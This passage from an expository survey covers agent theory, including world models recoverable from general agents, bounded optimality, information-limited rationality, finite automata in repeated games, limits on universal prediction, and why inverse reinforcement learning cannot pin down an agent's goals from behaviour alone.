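Researchers can look for more direct evidence inside the agent by training a probe to read features of the world, such as the position of pieces on a board, from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. This can show that the agent uses a representation, which behaviour alone cannot show. Richens and colleagues warn that the probe may itself supply some of the structure it appears to find. They also think altering the activity risks circularity, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming it has a causal model.

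Some of the disagreement is about words. Zhihui Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and even policies that contain a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that someone could recover a model from such an agent's policy, however the agent was trained. Their theorem does not show that the agent needs a separate model or has to plan, so a method like MR.Q's could still produce a general agent.

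### What generality implies for size

Whether or not the agent uses the model, its policy has to be large enough to carry the information. The extraction procedure is a short program, so

K(P̂) ≤ K(π) + K(n) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program, as before, π is the agent's policy for all its goals, and P̂ is the model recovered with n trials. For example, suppose a world has 20 states and five actions, and each action has two possible outcomes with unrelated probabilities. With 100 trials, the agent can switch at any of 101 points for each of the 100 probabilities. An optimal policy therefore carries up to about 670 bits of information about the world. A planner gives the reverse inequality, so an optimal general policy and the model have nearly the same description length, up to the accuracy that the goals can reveal.

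A similar argument applies to circuits. Suppose the world is deterministic, its states are strings of n bits, and a circuit computes the agent's action from the state and the goal. To find bit k of the next state after some action, we can let the agent choose between two goals. Both require it to return to the present state and take that action, but one requires bit k of the next state to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0. The goals also require different first actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it chose. Only one of the goals is possible, so any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to choose it. Running n copies of the policy circuit in parallel, one for each bit, gives the whole next state.

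The model therefore needs a circuit at most about n times as large as the general policy's and at most slightly deeper. For general agents in deterministic worlds, this bound is the missing counterpart to Proposition B.1, which compares the policy with Q*.

In some worlds, the model is harder to compute than the policy for a single task, but this gap can close when the agent has to handle many tasks. In the world where pressing a button evaluates a circuit, an agent with a single task just has to press the button. A general agent might first have to pull one lever if the output will be 1 and another if it will be 0. Its policy then has to evaluate the circuit, so it is as hard to compute as the model. Likewise, an owner who watches a machine through a camera can ignore the traffic in the background, unless some of the owner's goals are about traffic.

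A general policy can still be far harder to represent than the model. In the 3-SAT MDP, for example, an agent that can pursue any goal has to find satisfying assignments.

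## What is rational for an agent of limited size?

If a standard conjecture holds, no small agent can come close to the optimal policy in the worlds that Allender and colleagues constructed. Every small agent is then irrational by the usual definition of rationality, however well it is designed, so the definition is of little help to a designer choosing between agents that could actually exist.

Computer scientists, psychologists and game theorists have proposed standards of rationality that a limited agent can meet. Most still treat a rational agent as one that maximises something, but they variously limit the programs its machine can run, the information that passes from its senses to its actions, or the number of states in its memory. The choice of limit matters because a policy that is very demanding by one measure can be trivial by another.

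### The best program instead of the best action

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider an agent that runs on a particular machine M in a set of environments E, each with a known probability. V is the expected utility of everything that happens as a result. A perfectly rational agent acts according to

f* = argmax V(f, E), over all functions f from past observations to actions

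while a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

The second definition takes account of time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Nobody knows which one, but at least one of them scores best against a given set of opponents under tournament rules, and that program is bounded-optimal.

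A bounded-optimal agent can take actions that are wrong when considered alone. Suppose the workshop owner has a four-day lease and a good machine, but cannot keep track of the date. The owner's best rule is to run a good machine and always repair a worn one, which earns 2.875 on average. Never repairing earns 2.725, and an owner with a calendar could earn 3.025. If the machine is worn on the last morning, the rule makes the owner spend the day on a repair that will never pay off, instead of earning 0.4, but every rule that avoids this mistake without using the date earns less overall. Russell and Subramanian note a similar shift in moral philosophy, from judging single acts to judging general rules.

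I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by thinking. If the agent does this separately for each decision, it must find the best sequence of calculations, which can take longer than making the original decision. Judging whole programs avoids this regress, because the program already determines what the agent calculates and when it stops.

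Russell and Subramanian illustrate their definition with a machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses. In one of their numerical examples, the machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If quality is the chance of reading an address correctly, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds, the chances of sorting a letter correctly are:

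| Procedure | Accuracy if it finishes | Letters sorted correctly | Same, on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 7 seconds | 70% | 21% | 45.5% |

On the slower machine, the most accurate procedure finishes in time for only 30% of the letters, so it is not the best one to use. Running several procedures in turn does no better in this example. But in a larger simulation with 40 neural networks, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% without extra computing power.

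The example also shows how much the answer depends on the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in the same way as complexity theory does. A program l meets it if there is a constant k such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, or with k times the memory, and V* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity n. The program may need a better machine to match its rivals, but not one that keeps improving as the environments become more complex.

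Under this standard, one program can be good enough for many different deadlines. It runs a program designed for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. To match a program designed for a deadline of T seconds, it has to finish the program for the next power of two, which takes less than 2T. The shorter programs before it take less than another 2T in total, so a machine four times as fast can finish them all by the deadline.

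### Objections to bounded optimality

Bounded optimality also depends on the choice of environments. If a lock always has the same 20-bit code, the best program has the code built in and opens the lock at once. If every code is equally likely, the best program tries them one by one. Whether a program is rational therefore depends on which locks its designer expected it to face, and the definition doesn't specify which locks those should be.

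The definition also does not guarantee that the agent does well. In the worlds of Allender and colleagues, a bounded-optimal program may earn almost no reward, as long as no other program for the same machine earns more. The definition is meant to require no more of an agent than its machine allows, so we can infer little about an agent's performance from knowing that it is bounded-optimal.

The most serious objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be as hard as the problem it was meant to avoid. Abel (2019), in *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's observation that models of bounded rationality limit the alternatives but not the process of choosing among them. Finding the best small controller for a partly hidden world is NP-hard. Even for the mail sorter, John Binder showed that if a designer can learn about the deadlines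 only by querying their distribution, finding the best sequence of procedures can take exponentially many queries. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for richer sets of programs.

A defender of bounded optimality can reply that a standard doesn't have to be a method. We can compare two chess programs by their results without knowing the best possible program, and evolution or training may produce a good program that nobody could have derived. But perfect rationality was already a standard that nobody could use as a method, so this reply leaves bounded optimality with only one advantage over it, which is that some program meets the standard.

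That advantage still matters for design, because the best limited agent need not resemble an ideal agent with less computing power. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, points out that even approximate inference is intractable in general for many statistical problems. Where it is feasible, simple heuristics that do not use probabilities can sometimes outperform it with the same resources. Davis therefore argues that a limited agent should optimise how it represents its uncertainty as well as how it calculates. Russell and Subramanian similarly thought, though they called this unproven, that programs written to find the ideal answer, however long it takes, may be poor starting points for programs that have to answer in time.

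### A limit in bits

Psychologists often limit the information that flows from an agent's situation to its action, instead of its program. The policy complexity of an agent is the mutual information between states and actions,

I(S; A) = Σ p(s) π(a | s) log₂ [π(a | s) / p(a)]

where p(s) is the probability of state s, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that state, and p(a) is how often it takes action a overall. The sum is over all states and actions. If the agent ignores the state, the complexity is zero. The rational policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those with a complexity of at most C bits, and it has the form

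π(a | s) ∝ p(a) · exp(β Q(s, a))

The agent favours actions with high values and actions it often takes anyway. A higher limit C allows a higher β, which makes the policy depend more on the values and less on habit.

Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with its own correct action. An agent that is always right needs 2 bits. By symmetry, the best policy with fewer bits takes the correct action with some probability p and divides the remaining probability equally among the three wrong actions. Its complexity is

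I = 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3

where H(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p. Setting I to 1 gives p ≈ 0.81.

| Policy | Information | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 bits | 25% |
| Best random policy | 0.21 bits | 50% |
| Two actions, no randomness | 1 bit | 50% |
| Best random policy | 1 bit | 81% |
| Three actions, no randomness | 1.5 bits | 75% |
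| Correct action in every state | 2 bits | 100% |

Randomness helps because the limit applies to the average amount of information, and eliminating the last few errors takes a lot of information. The first bit raises the success rate by 56 percentage points and the second by only 19. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, a random policy never beats the best deterministic one.

This limit has little to do with the agent's size. The 81% policy still has to contain the correct action for all four states, so it takes no less memory than the perfect one. Policy complexity doesn't measure the computation needed to find the right action. In the 3-SAT MDP, the first action is a choice between two options, so its policy complexity is at most 1 bit, even though choosing correctly is NP-complete.

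### Limited people and limited gridworlds

Fang and Sims (2021), in *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*, tested this account on published data from 78 people. On each trial, a person saw a picture and pressed one of three keys, only one of which was right for that picture. People learned more slowly with six pictures at once than with two or three.

Policy complexity does not explain this. With three keys, no policy needs more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however many pictures there are, and Fang and Sims found that the complexity of the optimal policy was almost constant across set sizes. They therefore added the cost of recognising the picture. If X is the person's internal representation, the limit becomes

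I(S; X) + I(X; A) ≤ C

Identifying one of two pictures takes 1 bit and identifying one of six takes 2.6, so the total number of bits now grows with the number of pictures. In one version of the model, people's estimated total levelled off at about 2.9 bits, which would explain why they were nearly perfect with two or three pictures and did worse with more.

The evidence for a fixed limit is weaker than this suggests. Both versions of the combined model have a separate trade-off between reward and information for each number of pictures, so part of the effect comes from fitted parameters. A model with only policy complexity and the same freedom to vary this trade-off fits almost as well as the better combined version, and it predicts individual choices better than the version that levels off at 2.9 bits.

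*Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) examines when a limited agent should specialise. The agent starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a goal that appears in one of two places. Its internal representation can preserve only a limited number of bits about the true state. When the goals are on opposite edges, 1 bit is nearly enough, because the agent mainly has to know which way to go. Below 1 bit, its performance drops sharply.

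An agent with too little capacity favours whichever goal is closer, especially if that goal also appears more often. If the goals are equally good, it moves towards each with equal probability, which Turner and colleagues call a "coverall" strategy.

Some of this hedging comes from the choice of objective. The agent imitates the optimal policy as closely as its capacity allows, rather than maximising reward directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two policies, and it is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the optimal policy sometimes takes. Suppose an agent must choose once between left and right, left is correct 70% of the time, and the agent has no information about the current case. Always going left maximises reward and succeeds 70% of the time, but minimising the divergence means going left with 70% probability, which succeeds only 58%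 of the time.

Turner and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the imitating agent loses. If D is the lowest achievable average divergence and γ is the discount factor, the loss is at most

√D / (√2 (1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.9, the total reward is at most 10, and the bound falls below 1 only if D is less than 0.0002. The theorem therefore guarantees good performance only for an agent that is almost a perfect copy, and it does not show that agents with less capacity must do badly.

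A limited agent can also change what it aims for. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) measures complexity by how far a policy departs from the agent's default behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent that wanders at random can shift its behaviour by only 1 bit per step, which is too little to reach a distant target region reliably. The paper's algorithm adds an intermediate goal within reach. Once the agent has adopted a policy for that goal as its new default, it can reach the original target.

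### Counting to the last round

Game theorists usually limit players' memory by modeling each player as a finite automaton, like the three-state controller for the covered workshop. The automaton's observations are the other player's moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Both should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. Cooperation in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both should defect in round 99 too, and the same argument applies all the way back to round 1. In every equilibrium the players earn 0, although they could have earned 200 each by always cooperating.

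Now suppose neither player has more than 99 states, and both use the "grim" strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. This takes only two states. A player would gain 1 by defecting only in round 100, but no automaton with 99 states can do this. While the other player keeps cooperating, the automaton must revisit a state by round 100 and then repeat the same cycle of actions, so its action in round 100 is one it has already taken. It can first defect in round 99 at the latest, which gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next. Neither player can do better by switching to another automaton, so cooperation in all 100 rounds is an equilibrium.

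Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive even if the players have enough states to count the rounds. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that for any positive integer k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. The equilibrium has to be more elaborate than the grim strategy. The players follow a long pattern of moves that uses most of their states, leaving too few to count the rounds.

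With exponentially many states in T, the players can carry out any strategy for T rounds, and the usual equilibria return. That many states takes little memory, because b bits give 2ᵇ states. Counting to 100 takes only seven bits, and a large enough fixed multiple of T bits gives exponentially many states. An ordinary computer playing 100 rounds has far more memory than that, so this explanation for cooperation applies to real machines only if something else keeps their strategies simple.

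Rubinstein reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cooperation with a model that doesn't limit the number of states. The game never ends, and the players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few states as possible. If both use the grim strategy, neither ever needs the state in which it punishes the other, so each prefers to remove it. But a player without that state always cooperates, and the other can exploit this, so full cooperation is not a solution. The players can either defect forever or alternate between the two outcomes in which only one of them defects, which gives each an average of 1 per round if they take equal turns.

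Small changes to the model alter this result. If both players defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, they use the punishing state once, so both need it at the start. This is an ordinary equilibrium, but Rubinstein also lets players remove states during the game, and they would drop the punishing state after the first round. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, do not let players remove states during the game, and show that the equilibrium payoffs of symmetric games with two actions lie on the two diagonals of the payoff table. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if using more memory reduces a player's payoff and players can choose their automata at random, the full range of equilibrium payoffs is possible again.

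These results show that limited memory does not by itself make players cooperate. A cap on memory can prevent a player from exploiting the last round, but when using memory lowers a player's payoff, the player can do better by discarding the threat that makes cooperation stable.

### Why a general predictor cannot be simple

A small agent may not be able to do well in every world, even if we exclude worlds that are too complicated. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit of this kind for programs that predict sequences of bits. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, and it may use as much time, memory and data as it needs.

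For any predictor, we can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong, by running the predictor and making each bit the opposite of its prediction. For example, suppose a predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. The sequence it gets wrong every time is 101010…, which is hardly complicated. In general, a program for the troublesome sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so

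K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program, as before, and c is a constant. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits, its troublesome sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least about n as well.

Legg also shows that little more than this is enough. Of the finitely many programs of up to n bits, some number h never stop producing bits. A predictor that has h built in can run all the programs in parallel, wait until h of them have produced enough bits, and use one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next bit. Storing h takes n bits plus a logarithmic term, so for n = 1,000 the predictor needs about 1,020 bits plus a constant. No general method can calculate h, and the predictor can't learn it from the sequence either.

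Legg's theorem covers only predictors that a computer can run, so the limit does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a universal agent, even though AIXI's definition fits on a page. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It extends Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which quickly learns to predict any computable sequence. No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method, but the theorem does apply to any program that approximates them. If such a program is 10,000 bits long, there is some sequence of roughly that complexity or less that it never learns to predict. Legg extends the conclusion to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict the rewards of its actions.

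*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that, even without limits on computation, no agent's performance eventually approaches the optimum in every computable environment. For some ways of discounting the future, there are agents that approach the optimum on average over time, but they are not computable.

Legg's bound on program length matters less in practice than it may seem, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. It runs all short programs for a limited but growing time and predicts with one that matches the bits seen so far. However, this predictor needs exponential time, and Legg points out that his original argument also works for measures of complexity that include time,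 so a fast predictor fails on some sequence that a computer can generate about as fast.

Each of these sequences is tailored to one predictor, so an agent is unlikely to meet one by accident, but it could if its environment contained an opponent that could work out its next move. Neyman's survey gives theorems of this kind for matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If one player's automaton is exponentially larger than the other's, the player with the larger automaton can eventually win almost every round. If it is larger by less than an exponential factor, the other player can still roughly break even by choosing a long cycle of moves at random and repeating it.

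### What remains of expected utility

Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's theorem as essentially a bounded optimality result, with a limit on memory instead of speed. In both cases, the agent still maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense but has fewer options. Rubinstein changes the objective by having players also prefer to use less memory. Limits on information leave the reward unchanged but, as in the four-state example, can make it rational to act at random. Christopher Cherniak's "minimal rationality", which Abel also discusses, only requires an agent to attempt some of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires, not to maximise anything.

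The measures also disagree about which policies are demanding. Suppose an agent receives a random string of 20 bits and has to respond in one of three ways:

| Task | Policy complexity | Constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | Automaton that reads one bit at a time | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the number of ones is odd | 1 bit | Large | 2 states | Short |
| Repeat the whole string | 20 bits | No gates | More than a million states | Short |
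| Give the yes/no answer from a fixed random table | About 1 bit | Large | About 100,000 states | About a million bits |

An agent that can pass on only 1 bit per decision can do the first task perfectly but not the second, while the second is easy for a shallow circuit and the first is very hard. Which policy is rational for a limited agent therefore depends on what limits it. A person pressing keys may be limited by how reliably they recognise the pictures. A neural network that has to answer in one pass may be limited by its number of layers, and letting it write out intermediate steps changes which program is best for it.

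## Can an agent's aims be recovered as the simplest account of its behaviour?

An observer of a limited agent sees what it does, but not what it wants or what limits it. The observer can try to infer both by looking for the simplest account that fits the agent's behaviour. In the workshop with twenty machines, someone who knows how the machines work can replace the huge table of the owner's best actions with a single statement that the owner wants the highest takings and plans well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

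Many goals can fit the same behaviour, and the simplest one need not be the agent's. To find the right goal, an observer also has to assume something about how the agent plans and where it goes wrong.

### Goals as short descriptions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. Ng and Russell still considered rewards worth finding, calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

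Whether a reward is more succinct than a policy depends on the measure. Suppose the observer knows the rules of the world, M, and assumes that the agent plans perfectly, with a fixed rule for ties. A short program can then compute the policy π from the reward R, so

K(π | M) ≤ K(R | M) + c

where K(x | M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given M. But every policy also has a made-to-measure reward, R_π, which pays 1 for the action that the policy takes and 0 for any other. A program for π needs only a few extra lines to compute R_π. The shortest reward that explains a policy is therefore as long as the policy itself, give or take a constant. By this measure, naming a goal saves almost nothing over the shortest program for the behaviour.

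A reward can be much simpler than the optimal policy if we measure complexity by circuit size instead. In the 3-SAT MDP, the reward is in AC0, but no polynomial-size circuit can compute the optimal policy unless NP is in P/poly. The simplest reward never needs a much larger circuit than the policy, because a circuit for R_π only has to run the policy's circuit and compare its output with the action taken. Ng and Russell's claim therefore holds up well for policies that an agent must store in a form it can use quickly.

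The simplest reward that fits an agent's behaviour may still be the wrong one. In the world where pressing a button evaluates a circuit, an agent that wants the output to be 1 has a P-complete reward function, but its behaviour also fits a much simpler reward that gives 1 for pressing the button. An observer who inferred the simpler reward would expect the agent to keep pressing after someone had disconnected the button.

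### One policy, several readings

People do not plan perfectly, so an observer has to infer how they plan as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would reveal nothing new.

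Every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could be one that produces that policy whatever the reward. This makes it risky to help someone on the basis of their behaviour alone. If a helper has to choose between two options whose rewards could each be anywhere from −1 to 1, the wrong choice can lose 2 units of reward, and even tossing a coin can lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, there is a reward function for which the regret is at least half of the worst possible.

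Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, might seem to solve the problem. Suppose the owner of one machine has a three-day lease and never repairs the machine, which earns slightly less than the best plan. At least four accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action that scores highest today | The takings | Repair a worn machine unless it is the last day |
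| Runs the machine whatever the reward | Always 0 | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Takes the action that scores highest today | 1 for running, 0 for repairing | Run the machine every day |
| Takes the action that scores lowest today | −1 for running, 0 for repairing | Repair the machine every day and earn nothing |

Most people would choose the first account, in which the owner wants money but ignores tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate and construct similar accounts for every policy: a planner that ignores the reward, a greedy planner with the reward R_π, and a planner that minimises −R_π. In the workshop example, the degenerate accounts don't have to specify the takings, so they are at least as simple as the sensible one.

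For the general proof, take any planner and reward that fit. A short program can apply the planner to the reward and output the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

No account can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate account consists of the policy and a few extra lines, so its complexity is close to K(π). All three are thus within a constant of the simplest possible account in complexity.

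Reversing the sign of the reward causes a similar problem. If a planner p and a reward R fit an agent's behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of any reward before applying p. For example, we might explain someone's behaviour by saying that they want to be healthy but sometimes give in to temptation. We could explain the same behaviour almost as briefly by saying that they want to be ill and usually fail.

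The constants depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could encode the sensible account as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which short programs can perform operations such as flipping a sign. Even a small constant can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an account's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The theorem limits how much simpler the sensible account can be than the others, but it does not prove that they are all equally simple.

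### Why the sensible account is probably longer

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is considerably longer than the shortest one. They argue for this but don't prove it, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". They take it to mean agreeing with human judgements about what is rational, and those judgements contain a lot of information.

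People will pay more or less for an item after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of this behaviour has to specify how much of each price reflects a preference and how much reflects an error.

The policy does not determine which actions are errors, because people disagree about what counts as one. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a problem about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Each such judgement adds information that is not in the behaviour, which makes the account longer.

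This argument is weaker for simpler agents. If a robot's program consists of a planner and a reward function, and no shorter program produces the same behaviour, then the intended account is about as short as the degenerate ones. The same could be true of people if their brains keep values and planning separate. An observer would then still be unable to tell which account is right by simplicity alone.

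### Does a limit on computing time change the result?

All three degenerate accounts contain the policy, either in the planner or in the reward. Some optimal policies have no small circuit, so a complexity measure that includes computing time might seem to rule these accounts out.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the program. They sketch a proof that the planner that ignores the reward is still among the simplest accounts. The same holds for the other two planners if planners can read the reward function's code.

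The sensible account also has to produce the actions, so a planner that ignores the reward can contain the sensible planner and the sensible reward, run them, and take about the same time. The same argument applies to circuits, because any circuit that chooses actions by applying a planner to a reward is already a circuit for the policy. Real agents also compute their actions with limited resources, so an observer cannot see a policy that requires an impossibly large circuit.

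A limit on computing time could help if the observer counted only the reward's circuit and ignored the computation needed for perfect planning. An agent that somehow acted optimally in the 3-SAT MDP would then have a short explanation, that it wants to satisfy formulas, while R_π would be much longer. But if the observer also ignored the computation needed for perfect minimising, the reversed account would be just as short, so the observer would have to assume from the start that agents maximise.

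Some researchers have proposed a measure of goal-directedness based on this gap. A policy scores highly if every policy that achieves the goal as well is much more complex than the goal and the beliefs behind the policy, with computing time counted towards complexity. R_π does not raise a policy's score, because it is as complex as the policy it explains. It is an open question whether any such measure would pick out the sensible account of an agent that makes systematic mistakes, as people do. Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar tricks to work against many other measures, but they have not proved this.

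### Assuming how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err. People often agree about one another's aims, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values. It handles random mistakes well but not repeated ones. If short-sightedness keeps an owner from ever repairing a worn machine, an observer who assumes noisy but far-sighted planning will conclude that the owner dislikes repairs.

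Even if the assumption is right, some ambiguity remains. With two states and two actions, the workshop has four unknown rewards, but the owner's behaviour supplies only two independent probabilities, one for each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full set of rewards that fit equally well:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here h can be any function of the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

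Suppose the lease never ends, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and h is 1 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. The formula turns the takings into a very different reward:

| | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takings | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Equivalent reward | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

An owner with the second reward seems to love repairing worn machines, but behaves exactly like an owner who wants the takings. The two will act differently only if the world changes. If repairs stop working, the owner who wants the takings will mostly run the worn machine for 0.4 a day, while the other will mostly keep repairing it in vain for 0.9 a day.

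Observing behaviour in more than one environment can narrow down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for noisily rational agents, behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules determines the reward up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. But Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that the set of possible rewards is larger when the horizons are unknown.

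In games, a learner can create the variety it needs by using its own play to put the other player in different situations. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes this approach and aims to recover only the part of the reward that matters strategically.

All of these methods depend on the assumed planner. If the planner is unknown, the degenerate accounts still fit however many environments are observed, because a person's behaviour across all of them is just a larger policy. The agent's beliefs may be unknown too. An owner who wants money but wrongly thinks repairs never work will leave a worn machine alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity. The procedure for recovering a world model from an agent's choices avoids this ambiguity only because the observer sets the agent's goals.

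A better model of human error seems to help. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of people's biases caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead and ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse doubts that anyone can completely remove the ambiguity and the modelling errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

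The ambiguity may not matter for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's true reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This guarantee does not extend to correcting the expert's mistakes or acting in a changed world.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

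An observer can also ask how well any goal explains an agent's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. For a given utility function, they consider noisily rational policies π_β, where β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. The score is the accuracy of the best of these policies at predicting the agent's actions, compared with random guessing:

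score = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1 / number of actions)]

The score for several decisions is the sum over all of them.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an average log-probability of −0.50, while a 50/50 guess gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

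A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to policies that do worse than random. That works if the observer has a particular utility function in mind, but if the observer is searching for one, it amounts to assuming that agents maximise.

The made-to-measure reward R_π is also a problem here. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal very little. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) similarly proves that an agent is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over other variables, such as the states of the world, and mention penalising complex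 utility functions as an alternative.

The goal that best fits an agent's behaviour can still differ from its real goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. As the goal became easier to reach, the policies scored lower for goal-directedness with respect to the true reward, because more policies would have done well by accident. Their score with respect to the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true goal did.

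*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score depends on the observer's choice of variables, which supports this argument, although it is a definite number once the variables and environment are fixed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) recommends adding measures of goal-directedness to safety evaluations of advanced AI, but considers existing work too preliminary for reliable tests.

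### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same behaviour and opposite aims may differ internally. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. But this works only if we know what the program's variables represent, and the parts of a brain are not labelled with what they represent.

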